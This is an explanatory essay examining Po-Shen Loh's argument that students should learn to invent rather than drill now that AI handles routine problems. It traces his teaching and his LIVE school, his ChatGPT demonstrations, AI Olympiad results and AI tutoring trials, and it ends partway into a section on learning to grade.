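# Po-Shen Loh's argument that thinking matters more than routine skill in the age of AI

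## Po-Shen Loh's background in competition mathematics and teaching

Po-Shen Loh is an American mathematician who has taught at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh since 2010. Outside his field, people know him mainly as a former coach of the United States team at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly world contest for school students. He won a silver medal there in 1999 and was head coach from 2013 to 2023. According to his website, the team placed first in 2015, 2016, 2018 and 2019. His research is in extremal combinatorics, which includes the study of how the overall properties of a large network constrain its details. He also created Expii, which began in 2014 as an app of interactive puzzles and is now the parent of his other projects; NOVID, a contact-tracing app from the COVID-19 pandemic; and LIVE, an online mathematics school launched at the end of 2021.

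Since the spring of 2023 Loh has toured with an argument about what people should learn now that AI can do much of what schools teach. Most of it is already there in two early accounts, the Hertz Foundation's *Cultivating Critical Thinkers in the Age of AI* (2023) and a Wall Street Journal profile by Cohen (2023), *The Brilliant Math Coach Teaching America's Kids to Outsmart AI*. Loh does not number his steps, but the argument runs roughly like this:

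1. AI systems are very good at repeating known methods, so they will take over standard problems, meaning those whose method somebody has already worked out and taught.
2. AI systems cannot invent, so people stay useful on non-standard problems, where the solver has no ready method.
3. Education should therefore train invention, and mathematics suits this well as long as students meet problems they have never seen.
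4. Invention earns a living when it removes a difficulty from someone else's life (Loh's term is a "pain point"), so people must also understand one another.

Steps 1 and 2 are claims about machines, and a new machine can prove them wrong. Step 3 is a view about teaching that came out of contest mathematics and that Loh held well before ChatGPT.

### Standard and non-standard problems

A school test mostly checks whether a student listened and practised. The teacher shows a method, the class practises it on twenty similar questions, and the test has another question of the same kind. Such a question can be laborious, like multiplying two ten-digit numbers by hand, but it doesn't require the student to think of anything new. A problem is non-standard when the solver doesn't see at the start what to do, though it may be quite easy once they do. Loh made the same distinction in the announcement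 of a November 2024 lecture at the University of British Columbia, where problem-solving means inventing solutions to unfamiliar types of problem, something that "differs strongly from standardized exams".

The IMO is his model case because its organisers try to keep out problems whose answers contestants could have rehearsed. Contestants have four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems, each worth seven points. The International Mathematical Olympiad's *Regulations* require participating countries to propose new problems that have not been used in, or even suggested for, another competition. A committee in the host country narrows the proposals to a secret shortlist, from which the jury of team leaders picks the six problems. Leaders must tell the jury if they or their team already know a shortlisted problem. Loh, who took part in these meetings, has described coaches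 finding a similar problem in an obscure old contest, after which the jury would strike the proposal.

Although Olympiad problems are new, they stay within pre-university mathematics, and some techniques recur. Loh conceded this in Quanta Magazine's *The Coach Who Led the U.S. Math Team Back to the Top* (2021). He said a coach who cared only about winning would spend the last two months drilling "competition tricks inside and out", until the students could tear the exam apart "like robots". If tricks help that much, an Olympiad problem is partly standard for a contestant who has rehearsed enough of them.

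In May 2021, on the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Po-Shen Loh*, Loh measured a problem's difficulty by the number of "leaps of insight" its solution needs. A leap is a change of perspective or the choice of a tool, and rehearsal does not cover it. If the solver has *b* plausible ideas at each leap and the problem needs *k* leaps, there are about *b*ᵏ routes to search. With ten ideas at each leap, a one-leap problem has 10 routes and a three-leap problem has 1,000, which is why Loh says the three-leap problem is more than three times as hard. The search is even harder than this count suggests, because a solver who has made one correct leap often cannot tell that it was correct.

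In Loh's view, strong solvers rely on a heuristic sense, like a chess player's, of which lines to abandon, and they can only partly put it into words. Asked whether a computer could get as good at this, he said "Maybe," and added that he was not enough of an expert to know. So eighteen months before the release of ChatGPT, he had not settled on the view that machines could not invent, and step 2 of his later argument is much firmer than what he told Fridman.

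### The matchstick puzzle

Around fifth grade, Loh came across a puzzle that takes a single insight to solve. The goal is to make four equal triangles from six matches (toothpicks, when he tells it), with one whole match for each side.

Most people start by laying the matches on a table. Four separate triangles have twelve sides, so with only six matches, every match has to be a side of two triangles. This is impossible on a flat surface, because a match on the outer edge of the figure borders only one triangle. Two triangles that share a side already use five matches, and the sixth cannot complete a third. A triangular pyramid, or tetrahedron, works because it has four triangular faces and six edges, and each edge belongs to exactly two faces.

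Following this takes no mathematics beyond counting. The obstacle is that the solver assumes, without noticing, that the matches must lie flat. But the puzzle is old. Macmillan's textbook figure *The matchstick problem* comes from an article that M. Scheerer published in Scientific American in 1963, and for a reader who remembers the pyramid from there, the puzzle is a standard problem that requires no invention.

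### Test preparation and teaching before ChatGPT

Loh complains that test preparation brings about this same change on purpose. He says so in *Going Beyond Borders with Mathematics*, a profile by the Mathematical Association of America, which runs the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) and coordinates the US Olympiad team. He tells parents that one way to do well in the AMC is to practise until the child has seen every type of question and can answer "cold without having to think". Some parents say they hope for exactly that, but Loh thinks they have lost the entire point. The question was valuable because a child who had never seen one like it would have to come up with something, and drilling removes that chance even as it raises the score.

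Loh recommends thinking through problems slowly instead of drilling. As a boy, he spent about half an hour on each problem his father found for him, compared with perhaps thirty seconds per problem in ordinary schoolwork. He admits that this pace alarms parents who favour drilling, since the child could have learned the method in half an hour of practice. He thinks the half hour of thinking trains the child to have new ideas.

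Loh believes that this training carries over from contest problems to other kinds of problems. He credits those years with his habit of approaching practical problems in unusual ways, and he told Fridman that many Soviet Olympiad medallists went on to do remarkable research. Neither example is strong evidence. The Soviet medallists were exceptionally able students who might have become researchers without any Olympiad, and we can't know whether Loh would have developed the same habit if he had grown up doing worksheets instead.

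Loh has long held this belief. In *The "Why" of Math*, a TEDxCMU talk, Loh (2018) presented mathematics as much more than memorizing equations and as a way to solve global problems. He wanted teaching to centre on the question "Why?", including the student's own "Why do I have to learn this?" In *Anyone Can Be a Math Person*, another video from his coaching years, he distinguished reciting formulas from reasoning and making decisions, which he considers the substance of mathematics. He still wanted to keep the formulas, because sines and logarithms show how simple steps of reasoning lead to surprising results, and he doubted that anyone could learn logic purely in the abstract.

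Loh told Fridman that exams make up 90% of the grade in his Carnegie Mellon courses. Students see every problem from his past exams beforehand and may bring all the notes they like. He guarantees that the new exam won't overlap with those problems or with anything he taught in class, and he makes up the questions the night before. "So the entire exam is invention," he said. Students usually struggle with the first exam, and he said that by the end of the course they can solve anything in the area. That is his own impression of his students, who attend a selective university.

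As national coach, Loh put less weight on winning than might be expected. Before his appointment, he warned the MAA that the team might do worse under him, because he would judge himself by how many of the students he read about in The New York Times twenty years later. At the summer camp for 60 students, he held evening seminars on subjects outside the IMO, such as quantum algorithms for factoring numbers, and he invited other countries' teams to train alongside the Americans. The US team won the IMO four times under him. These wins are weak evidence for his teaching, since each team's six contestants were already among the best in the country when he began coaching them. Loh himself seems to accept this, as he told the MAA that the victories were "not because I taught them anything".

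### LIVE and its incentives

LIVE is Loh's attempt to teach non-standard problems to far larger numbers of children. Two high-school students who are very good at mathematics lead an online class of middle-schoolers. The school's site gives the class size as 40, while Loh put it at about 30 in 2026. According to LIVE's sales material, the instructors present a problem the class has not seen and deliberately give no worked example first. The younger students type ideas into an on-screen chat, and the instructors pick out promising ones, write them up, and invite students, especially quiet ones, to come on and explain. If an answer is wrong, the instructor finds the part that was right and builds on it, a habit borrowed from improvised comedy. Two teaching assistants work off camera and look into anything the instructors cannot settle immediately. A professional actor or comedian, also unseen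 by the class, coaches the instructors on their delivery while they teach.

Loh's plan for growing the school depends on the actor. Teenagers who are brilliant at mathematics and also good with children are scarce and have many other things to do. LIVE pays them, but Loh's main offer is training in how to speak and perform, which he presents as an advantage in life and in getting into a top college. They need something to talk about while they practise, and mathematics is the easiest subject for them. An hour of teaching is therefore also an hour of coaching, which gives the teachers a selfish reason to turn up. On his website, Loh describes the arrangement as self-sustaining and able to grow "to any scale".

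He had reasoned about NOVID in the same way. An ordinary contact-tracing app alerts users after they have been exposed, so they can isolate to protect others, but it does almost nothing to reduce their own risk of falling ill. NOVID warned its users when infections were getting close in their network of contacts, while they could still protect themselves. In a May 2025 University of Ottawa lecture, *Using math to invent solutions to large-scale human problems*, Loh presented both inventions as ways to fix bad incentives.

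The explanation of why teenagers would want to teach is plausible, and the Hertz Foundation reported that the school employed over 100 of them by March 2023. The claim of "any scale" is harder to believe. A class of 40 needs five staff, four of whom must be able to follow whatever mathematical idea a child suggests. LIVE advertises that more than half of the instructors who finished high school in one recent year went on to MIT, Princeton or Harvard, and the supply of such people is limited, however good the incentive.

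It is unknown whether the younger students become better at inventing. LIVE's sales material lists the instructors' college destinations but gives no measured gains for the children they teach, and there seems to be no independent study of the question. Press coverage is no substitute for a comparison with similar children in other classes. CNN ran a piece in March 2024 headlined "Why this math professor is putting actors in classrooms", according to ExpertFile's directory entry *Po-Shen Loh*. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Math genius models how to be more human* (2023) is a warm portrait whose writer discloses that her son is a LIVE instructor.

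Loh sells classes in the kind of thinking he says people need. LIVE by Po-Shen Loh's *Free Trial Class* lists its one-hour session as "normally a $23 value". The curriculum leads up to MATHCOUNTS, AMC 8 and AMC 10, so the school prepares students for some of the contests he deplores drilling for, though it uses a different method. Cohen reported that the school's profits were covering the roughly $50,000 cost of the 2023 tour, and remarked that Loh was "also marketing his company" on it. In 2021 Loh had told Fridman that he charged for an earlier online course, the Daily Challenge, because it paid for everything else he did.

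His dislike of memorized mathematics predates LIVE, so the business cannot fully explain it. But the business does give him a stake in parents believing that the problem is urgent and that classes like his are the remedy. Loh says on his website that LIVE's profits fund free classes in places that had no access to advanced ones, such as rural America and inner cities, but he gives no figures there for the profits or the number of children who attend free.

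## 2023: ChatGPT repeats known methods, so people must invent

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Loh did not think it was a big deal. ChatGPT is a chatbot that runs on a large language model, an AI system that learns to produce text by training on a vast amount of it. An early version answered that one quarter is bigger than one third because four is bigger than three. Loh told The Minnesota Star Tribune that he and the "mathy people in my circle" found this very funny. He thought a machine that made such mistakes was not going to affect his life.

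Loh changed his mind on 14 March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model. He paid the $20 monthly fee, typed in a contest problem, and got back a solution that was correct and even elegant. His amusement turned to fear, and he began to worry about people's jobs. "And if it can do this today," he asked, "what's it going to be able to do in 10 years?" On 30 March, the Hertz Foundation published his answer for students. He argued that ChatGPT could already supply reasonable responses, so people were left with "the unreasonable things—the innovations".

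Loh had toured during the two previous summers, first to talk about NOVID and then about LIVE. In 2023 he toured with a new talk, "How to Survive the ChatGPT Invasion". Cohen reported in May that Loh planned to give 124 lectures in 65 cities before the next school year, carrying 170 pounds of speakers and equipment with him. An event notice by Aristy (2024), *Future-Proofing Our Children*, counted 100 cities and 250 audiences for the whole year. The talk was for parents as much as for children. In the abstract for his July talk at Purdue University, Loh (2023), *How to Survive the ChatGPT Invasion*, warned that children's job prospects were "in existential danger".

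### The problems he gave ChatGPT

The contest problem that impressed Loh in March was to find the prime factors of 899. A solver with no better idea would try the primes in turn, and only the tenth, 29, would work. It is quicker to notice that 899 is one less than 900:

899 = 30² − 1² = (30 − 1)(30 + 1) = 29 × 31

GPT-4 used this difference of two squares without a hint. Loh still counted that as repetition, which is reasonable because the trick is familiar to anyone who trains for contests. He told students that ChatGPT was "the world's most powerful tool at repeating things" and then offered to show them something it could not do.

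He asked it for the largest fraction less than ½ whose numerator and denominator are positive integers no greater than 10,000. A tempting guess is 4,999/10,000, but there is a larger one. If the fraction is *a*/*b*, it falls short of ½ by

½ − *a*/*b* = (*b* − 2*a*)/(2*b*)

Since the fraction is less than ½, *b* − 2*a* is a positive whole number, so it is at least 1. It equals 1 only if *b* is odd, and the largest odd denominator allowed is 9,999. That gives *a* = 4,999 and a gap of 1/19,998. If *b* − 2*a* is 2 or more, the gap is at least 2/20,000, which is almost twice as big. The answer is therefore 4,999/9,999. GPT-4's output included a wrong answer, a nonsensical justification and an apology.

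This problem is a good example of what Loh means by non-standard but not difficult, since it takes only school algebra. But it is standard for a number theorist. A Farey sequence lists in order all the fractions with denominators below some limit, and any two neighbours *a*/*b* and *c*/*d* in the list satisfy *bc* − *ad* = 1. With ½ as the larger neighbour, this becomes *b* − 2*a* = 1, and the solution follows easily. GPT-4 therefore failed to find or apply a method, but its failure doesn't show that no known method could solve the problem.

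On 25 August, at a middle school in Dublin, California, Loh let the audience suggest the prompts. According to The Dublin Shield, a student newspaper, ChatGPT solved simple quadratics, differentiated a complicated function, and correctly answered whether Tetris pieces can exactly cover a 10 × 17 grid. They can't, because the grid has 170 squares, each piece covers 4, and 170 is not divisible by 4.

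That question sounds more inventive than it is. A harder version would be to cover a 10 × 10 grid with only T-shaped pieces. The number of squares is divisible by 4, so the solver needs another idea, such as colouring the grid like a chessboard. Each T covers one or three black squares, so 25 pieces would cover an odd number of black squares, but the grid has 50.

ChatGPT did worse elsewhere in the Dublin demonstration. It got an equation with an absolute value wrong until someone told it the answer was wrong, and it incorrectly solved problems from MATHCOUNTS, the middle-school contest. The newspaper concluded that ChatGPT had only been testing approaches to see which one worked, and "couldn't think". Testing approaches is an odd thing to criticize, since Loh himself describes human problem-solving as a search among plausible ideas.

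A few live prompts are a small sample, but exam results from the same year support Loh's argument. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says the model scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college admissions test, which put it around the 89th percentile. It scored 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, one of the contests that lead towards the US Olympiad team. The AMC 10 has 25 questions with five choices each and awards six points for a correct answer, so random guessing also scores 30 on average. A blank paper would have scored 37.5, because each unanswered question earns 1.5 points. GPT-4 did better on the AMC 12, which is meant for older students, with 60 points. Still, the gap between its SAT and contest results is about what one would expect from Loh's distinction.

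By January 2024, Loh was less sure how to distinguish repeating a known method from inventing one. At Roxbury Latin, a school in Boston, he asked ChatGPT for the integral of sin(*x*) from −3 to 3. The routine method is to evaluate the antiderivative, −cos(*x*), at both ends and subtract. ChatGPT answered zero and explained that the areas on either side of the origin cancel by symmetry. Loh calls this "an insight that goes beyond doing a normal math problem" in Roxbury Latin's *Dr. Po-Shen Loh Combines AI, Education, and Art* (2024). But calculus courses teach the same shortcut for every function with this symmetry, so the problem was standard by his own definition. It seems that even an expert can have trouble telling whether the idea in a machine's answer is new.

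### The next-word argument

Loh attributed ChatGPT's failures on unfamiliar problems to the way it chooses words. "The role of the GPT is to always say the most obvious next word," he told students, whereas invention may mean saying something non-obvious. The Wildcat Tribune, another student newspaper, reported that he called it a "pattern-matching engine" in Dublin. He estimated that a person trains on about a million words and a large language model on a trillion, which gives the model the collective experience of a million people. His figure for people is far too low, since a child hears millions of words a year, but a model does train on far more words than a person. That difference would explain why a machine that only matches patterns does so well on problems that someone has already written up.

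The explanation is partly right about how GPT-4 works. OpenAI first trained the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a document, then adjusted it using human feedback on its answers. OpenAI found that the model's exam performance came mainly from the first stage. But the word "always" is wrong. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the system usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely tokens.

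Randomness alone is not invention. The bigger difficulty for Loh's argument is that whether a step is obvious depends on the steps before it. Once someone has written 899 as 900 − 1, the step to 30² − 1² is obvious. Each step in a long solution can be quite likely given the previous ones, and the solution can still reach a result nobody has found before. Human proofs are often like this too.

The remaining difficulty is the leaps, where the right idea is an unlikely one. Loh's way of counting them, from his 2021 conversation with Fridman, suggests how a machine could get past them. If it picks the right idea one time in ten at each leap, it will solve a three-leap problem about once in 1,000 attempts. In 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Someone or something must still recognise the correct attempt, but the machine can produce one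 without favouring non-obvious ideas.

Good evidence supports a weaker version of Loh's claim. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 pairs of tasks that were equally complex but not equally common in text on the internet. GPT-4 correctly answered 622.4 when asked to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. The familiarity of the answer also mattered. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sequence of words and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one.

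These tasks require applying a rule to unusual material, not inventing anything, so they test reliability more than originality. Loh's argument also requires GPT-4 to be incapable of handling unfamiliar material, but McCoy and colleagues showed only that it did worse, still getting 13 per cent right.

Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing originality in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*. They had in mind wordplay such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The joke's writer has to know the punchline before writing the question, even though the punchline comes last. In one of their tasks, a model learned from examples of the form "child, child, parent", drawn from a hidden network, then had to produce new triples in which both children belonged to the parent. It was scored on the share of its output that was valid, different from the rest, and absent from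 the training examples.

Models trained to predict one token at a time memorized more and scored lower than models trained to predict several tokens together. This supports Loh's suspicion that next-word training works against planning ahead. But the researchers describe next-token learning as inefficient here, whereas in earlier work on a different puzzle it failed completely. They also acknowledge that their networks are very simple stand-ins for research or wit.

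A chatbot also does not always choose the best-known method. Two education researchers gave ChatGPT a version of Plato's puzzle about how to double the area of a square. The famous answer is to build the new square on the diagonal of the old one. According to the University of Cambridge's *ChatGPT seemed to think on the fly*, it used its own idiosyncratic approach, although it "knew" the classical one, and made mistakes much as a student might. A less obvious answer can be a worse one, but one would not expect it from a machine that always says the most obvious thing.

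### How later models handled unfamiliar problems

Loh's demonstrations showed only what ChatGPT failed to do on the day he gave them. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, tested successive models on problems written for the tests, and his results show how quickly evidence of such failures can become outdated.

In *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins*, Davis and Aaronson (2023) tested GPT-4 on 105 original high-school and college problems in science and mathematics. The tests began during Loh's tour and ran between June and August 2023. Code Interpreter, which OpenAI released that July, let the model write and run programs. A program of a few lines can find 4,999/9,999 by checking every denominator up to 10,000. GPT-4 did best when a single formula was enough, and often did poorly when it had to combine several calculations or picture something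 in space. It could find the probability that a random 100 × 100 matrix of zeros and ones is invertible in binary arithmetic, yet it wrongly answered that two people who each live 10 miles from Lake Michigan could not live 100 miles apart.

In September 2024 Davis gave the same problems to o1-preview, a newer OpenAI model, and reported the results in *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems* (2024).

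| Type of problem | Number of problems | Fully correct: GPT-4 with Code Interpreter, 2023 | Fully correct: o1-preview, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical, with arbitrary details | 32 | 10 | 24 |
| No calculation needed | 53 | 31 | 48 |
| Numerical, of more natural interest | 20 | 12 | 18 |
| Total | 105 | 53 | 90 |

The middle row makes GPT-4 look better than it was, because 36 of those 53 problems had only two possible answers. The later model may also have benefited, because the problems and solutions had been online for a year, though Davis doubted that this mattered much. The later model surprised him by using a formula for the area of a polygon to decide whether three cities lay in clockwise order. It put their latitudes and longitudes into the formula, and the sign of the result gave the direction. Davis could not tell whether the model had learned this procedure in training or put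 it together from others.

Davis then put together 20 problems, 17 of them new, that he wanted to be "technically easy but a little off the beaten track", which is close to Loh's own description of a non-standard problem. In June 2025 he gave them to three versions of ChatGPT. *A set of 20 handcrafted problems* (Davis, 2025) reports that the best version scored about 83% and the other two between 65% and 78%. Davis guessed that a capable mathematics student with computing software would get 80 to 90%. Although he calls himself a "notorious AI-skeptic" and had done his best to confuse the models, he concluded that it would now take a lot of work to collect many problems of this kind that the best model got wrong.

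One of the 20 asked for a proof that had taken Davis three hours to find. All three versions found a much simpler one, using a theorem of Cauchy's, unknown to Davis, about the width and perimeter of convex figures. Noticing that an old theorem settles a new problem is much of what mathematicians do, and Loh would surely call it having an idea if a twelve-year-old in one of his classes did it. The simpler proof therefore seems to be more than repetition, though a defender of Loh could object that the theorem was already in the literature.

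Some of the contrast between AI's routine methods and human invention remained in 2025. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* describes a problem about where a parabola meets a rotated copy of itself. Language models, including xAI's Grok 4, work out the equation of the rotated curve, substitute, and solve a quartic. A clever person can see that the rotation has the same effect here as a reflection, and just find where the parabola meets the mirror line. Both methods give the answer, so the less elegant one may be good enough for someone who only wants the problem solved.

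In 2026 a chatbot went well beyond school contests by settling the 80-year-old unit distance conjecture in geometry. Experts quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* called its method "clever" and "elegant". This result makes it hard to maintain that producing text word by word rules out new ideas. Loh's claim was a fair description of GPT-4 in 2023, but he was mistaken to present it as a consequence of how such systems work. His own question about the next ten years, which was answered in about three, should have made him more cautious.

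### Empathy, pain points and value

Loh's other advice in 2023 was to understand people. He told Cohen that the future of jobs lay in finding "pain points", and in Dublin he argued that people have a natural advantage in doing so. "We have the ability to [empathize]," he said, "because my biological hardware is compatible with your operating system." Because people have similar bodies and brains, which computers lack, one person can get a sense of how another feels by imagining being in the same position.

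This is a plausible account of how people understand each other, but a system without the hardware might still be able to find out what people need. A doctor can treat a pain she has never had, and a company can learn what annoys its customers by reading their complaints. To earn a living from a pain point, someone has to identify and remove it, and sharing the feeling is only one way to start. So the claim about empathy, like the claim about invention, depends on what machines will be able to do.

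Loh does not think the shared hardware is enough by itself. He urged students to learn to understand others, and made fun of high-school clubs whose only three members are a president, a vice president and a secretary. He said such clubs help students look emotionally intelligent, but there is no shortcut to emotional intelligence itself. He was already looking for a word to join the two halves of his advice, and told the Star Tribune that he wanted to build a "more thoughtful world", where "thoughtful" meant both thinking and kindness.

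Loh argued that students should use this understanding to create value. In Dublin, he said that most people concentrate on getting things, such as a college place, a scholarship or a good job. He wanted students to come up with ideas and help others, partly for their own benefit, because the money they will earn "comes from other people". In *Tips for Students*, an article for gifted children and their parents, he connected this with his teaching, arguing that one person who thinks mathematically can create something that has a very large effect.

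He illustrated the point with a woman who approached him after a talk. She worked in corporate restructuring, which he explained as firing people, and she related to what he had said about value. When her team decides whom to dismiss, it compares how much value employees have brought.

The story is a good reason for one employee to follow Loh's advice, but a weaker one for a whole generation. The team compares employees with each other, so if all of them create more value, somebody still ranks last. The comparison may soon include machines. Loh told Cohen that "people who make value will always have opportunities", but an employer who can get the same value more cheaply from software doesn't need to pay a person for it. AI could lower how much people can charge for their work without changing how much that work helps others.

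Loh gave teaching as an example of work that would remain. He said at Roxbury Latin that students who only want methods can go to books or the internet. A teacher's job, he said, is "to channel human interest", and he had become good at things himself because he saw a real person with those skills and wanted to be like them. He added that nobody says they want to be ChatGPT when they grow up. This argument is stronger than his argument about predicting the next word, because it holds even if ChatGPT is good at mathematics. But it assumes that schools will keep paying teachers to channel students' interest once software can explain the methods.

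## 2024 and 2025: why learn to think when AI can solve new problems

On 25 July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that two of its AI systems had solved four of the six problems from that month's IMO. They scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. The organisers had picked the problems for being new, so the systems could not have looked up the answers. Loh had said in his 2023 talks that people would keep their advantage on problems of this kind.

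### AI at the Olympiad

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) explains how the systems worked. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the hardest of the six, which only five contestants solved. It writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. AlphaProof searches over possible steps, and each proof that passes the check is used to train its language model. It trained this way on millions of problems in the weeks before the contest, and during the contest it trained on variations of the actual problems that it had generated itself.

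AlphaProof practised on more problems than the parents Loh complains about could ever make their children do. But it had to find each proof itself, which is closer to the half hours Loh spent on single problems as a boy than to a worksheet. Loh had told students that ChatGPT's role was to say the obvious. A year later, Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who helped mark AlphaProof's solutions, was impressed that the program had come up with a "non-obvious construction".

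The systems worked under different conditions from the students. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the systems needed up to three days for some of them, while contestants get nine hours for all six. The systems solved neither of the two combinatorics problems.

Most of these reservations disappeared within a year. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI language model worked on the new problems in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet. According to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), it solved five problems for 35 points, just enough for gold, and a Google DeepMind system got the same score. Only 26 of the 630 contestants did better. OpenAI's model gave no answer to the sixth problem, and its developers were pleased that it could recognize when it had no solution.

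### What Loh conceded

Loh soon acknowledged the 2024 result, calling it a "breakthrough" in his abstract for a November 2024 lecture at the University of British Columbia and asking, "What then, will become of people?" He thought it urgent to raise human intelligence and unite humanity "for the survival of the human race". He also promised advice on creative problem-solving skills, which he still considered crucial to success. He kept this recommendation even though his main reason for it, that machines could not do this kind of work, no longer held.

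He was more explicit in an August 2025 interview with EO, a video channel about entrepreneurs. TeamDay's summary of the interview, *Why Kids Must Learn to Grade, Not Just Do*, quotes him as saying that solving four out of six problems was "more than I can do". He added that AI's creativity could "probably surpass what we can do, too". WhatJobs' *AI Creativity Raises Questions About the Future of Human Thinking* reports that he admitted he had once believed machines could never match human creativity. His comparison with himself was generous to the 2024 systems, because they took three days, but by the time the interview came out, AI had solved five problems within the contest's time limit.

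This amounts to giving up step 2 of his argument, that AI systems cannot invent. Guild's *Defining Human Skills for an AI World* (2025), the description of a 2025 conference session, describes a world where AI can "out-think and out-create us" and identifies the danger as what people lose if they stop thinking for themselves. But the older promise still appeared in his publicity. Stony Brook University (2025) advertised his September lecture as showing how mathematical thinking helps people solve unfamiliar problems and embrace "what makes us irreplaceable".

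Loh now needed reasons to learn to think that would hold even if AI could think better than people. He offered several, some better than others.

### Thinking as exercise

In his best-known argument, Loh told EO that a student who has AI do the writing homework is like someone who says, "I'm going to drive my car one mile for exercise." The driver covers the mile but gets no exercise. Similarly, teachers assign an essay on *Macbeth* for what writing it does for the student, not because they need another essay. According to Weaving Words' *What you must know before AGI arrives* (2026), notes made from the captions of a later EO video with much the same wording, Loh thinks students who outsource their writing will grow up unable to think logically.

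Loh does not object to adults using AI for a task at work, where the result is what counts, and he uses it himself. On a visit to Nashville, he used it to research the local music scene, then formed his own picture of the place from the findings. "I was using AI to make myself better at that particular goal," he said.

The comparison has a great advantage over his 2023 argument, because better AI models can't make it false. Running is still good for the heart, even though cars have been faster than runners for over a century. But the comparison supports only the much weaker claim that thinking is healthy. Hardly anyone earns a living by running, so it doesn't address a parent's worries about a child's job prospects.

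Loh's argument also depends on the factual claim that students learn less when AI does the work. The most direct test is an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), summarised in *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), a study of AI tutoring. High-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but then did worse on exams without it. A version that gave only tutoring-style guidance avoided this harm. Both results fit Loh's comparison.

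Other trials show that AI designed to teach can make students work harder or better. Kestin and colleagues (2025) gave Harvard undergraduates two physics lessons, one in a well-designed active class and one with an AI tutor built for the course, and randomized which came first. On a test immediately afterwards, learning gains were roughly twice as large for the AI lesson as for the class. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 students in five British secondary schools. An expert checked every message the AI drafted before it went to the student, and students in these sessions did at least as well as those with a human tutor alone.

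Over two school years, Oreopoulos and Low tested Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the Khan Academy practice site, under ordinary conditions in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. Khanmigo asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use it during daily remedial mathematics sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. The other grades had their usual remedial lessons, often with other practice software.

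Students in the chosen grades moved up by 1.3 percentile ranks nationally each term, or between 0.06 and 0.08 standard deviations over a year. The implied gain for a student who took part for the whole second year was 0.14 standard deviations, which is the figure Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, prefers in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. It is a fair estimate of the effect of full participation, but it is weak evidence of the AI's effect, because earlier estimates for Khan Academy without an AI tutor imply similar gains per hour of practice.

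The tutor may have added so little because students hardly used it. Although 96% tried it, the median student sent it a message on only a third of practice days, and in 17% of exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Just 14.5% of messages contained a math question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is "ready to go" for a keen student who wants a good tutor, but that most students don't use it that way.

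These results support a modified version of the exercise claim. AI does harm when it replaces the student's effort and can help when it demands effort, but students left to themselves often avoid using it in ways that demand effort. None of the trials tests Loh's larger prediction about students growing up unable to think logically, because they measured results in mathematics or physics over periods from a single lesson to two years, while he was talking about writing and a whole childhood.

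### The case for routine practice

The exercise comparison also supports routine practice, which Loh might not welcome. People get fit by repeating movements that often serve no other purpose. If effort is what counts, then twenty similar questions on fractions are exercise too, even if a machine could answer them. The Tennessee gains probably came from roughly this kind of practice, with software choosing exercises at each student's level. To justify preferring unfamiliar problems, Loh also needs to show that they train something routine ones do not, which may well be true but does not follow from the comparison with running.

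Cognitive psychologists have a stronger argument for routine practice, that good judgment consists largely of practised knowledge. In a 1973 experiment, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master correctly placed far more pieces than a beginner when the position came from a real game, but had almost no advantage when the pieces were arranged at random. The master's advantage came from a large stock of familiar patterns rather than a better memory in general. Loh compares a strong solver's sense of which approaches to abandon to a chess player's, so this evidence bears directly on the skill he wants to teach.

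For example, Loh tells of laughing at once when the early ChatGPT claimed that a quarter is bigger than a third. He didn't have to invent anything to see the mistake, because he had known fractions since childhood. A nine-year-old who has not practised fractions would not see it and might well believe the claim.

The same thing happens to teachers. In a study led by Candace Walkington of Southern Methodist University, seven middle-school mathematics teachers used ChatGPT to adapt problems to their students' interests. Aniefuna reports in *What Happens When AI Suggests Minecraft for a Lesson on Circles?* that ChatGPT proposed Minecraft, a game built of square blocks, for a lesson on radius and diameter. A teacher needs only some knowledge of circles and Minecraft to catch that mismatch, not general training in critical thinking.

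Loh does not entirely disagree, since he wanted to keep formulas in the curriculum. But at Milton Academy, a school in Massachusetts, he told students that if they can solve a problem because they saw it before, "it doesn't count". This is a sensible rule for measuring invention, but it is too strict as advice on what to learn, because much of people's judgment draws on what they have seen before.

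### Learning to grade

Loh's next reason is that people used to go to school to learn how to do homework and exams, but "today, everyone needs to learn how to grade the homework". Grading here means deciding whether an answer, including an AI's, is right and good.

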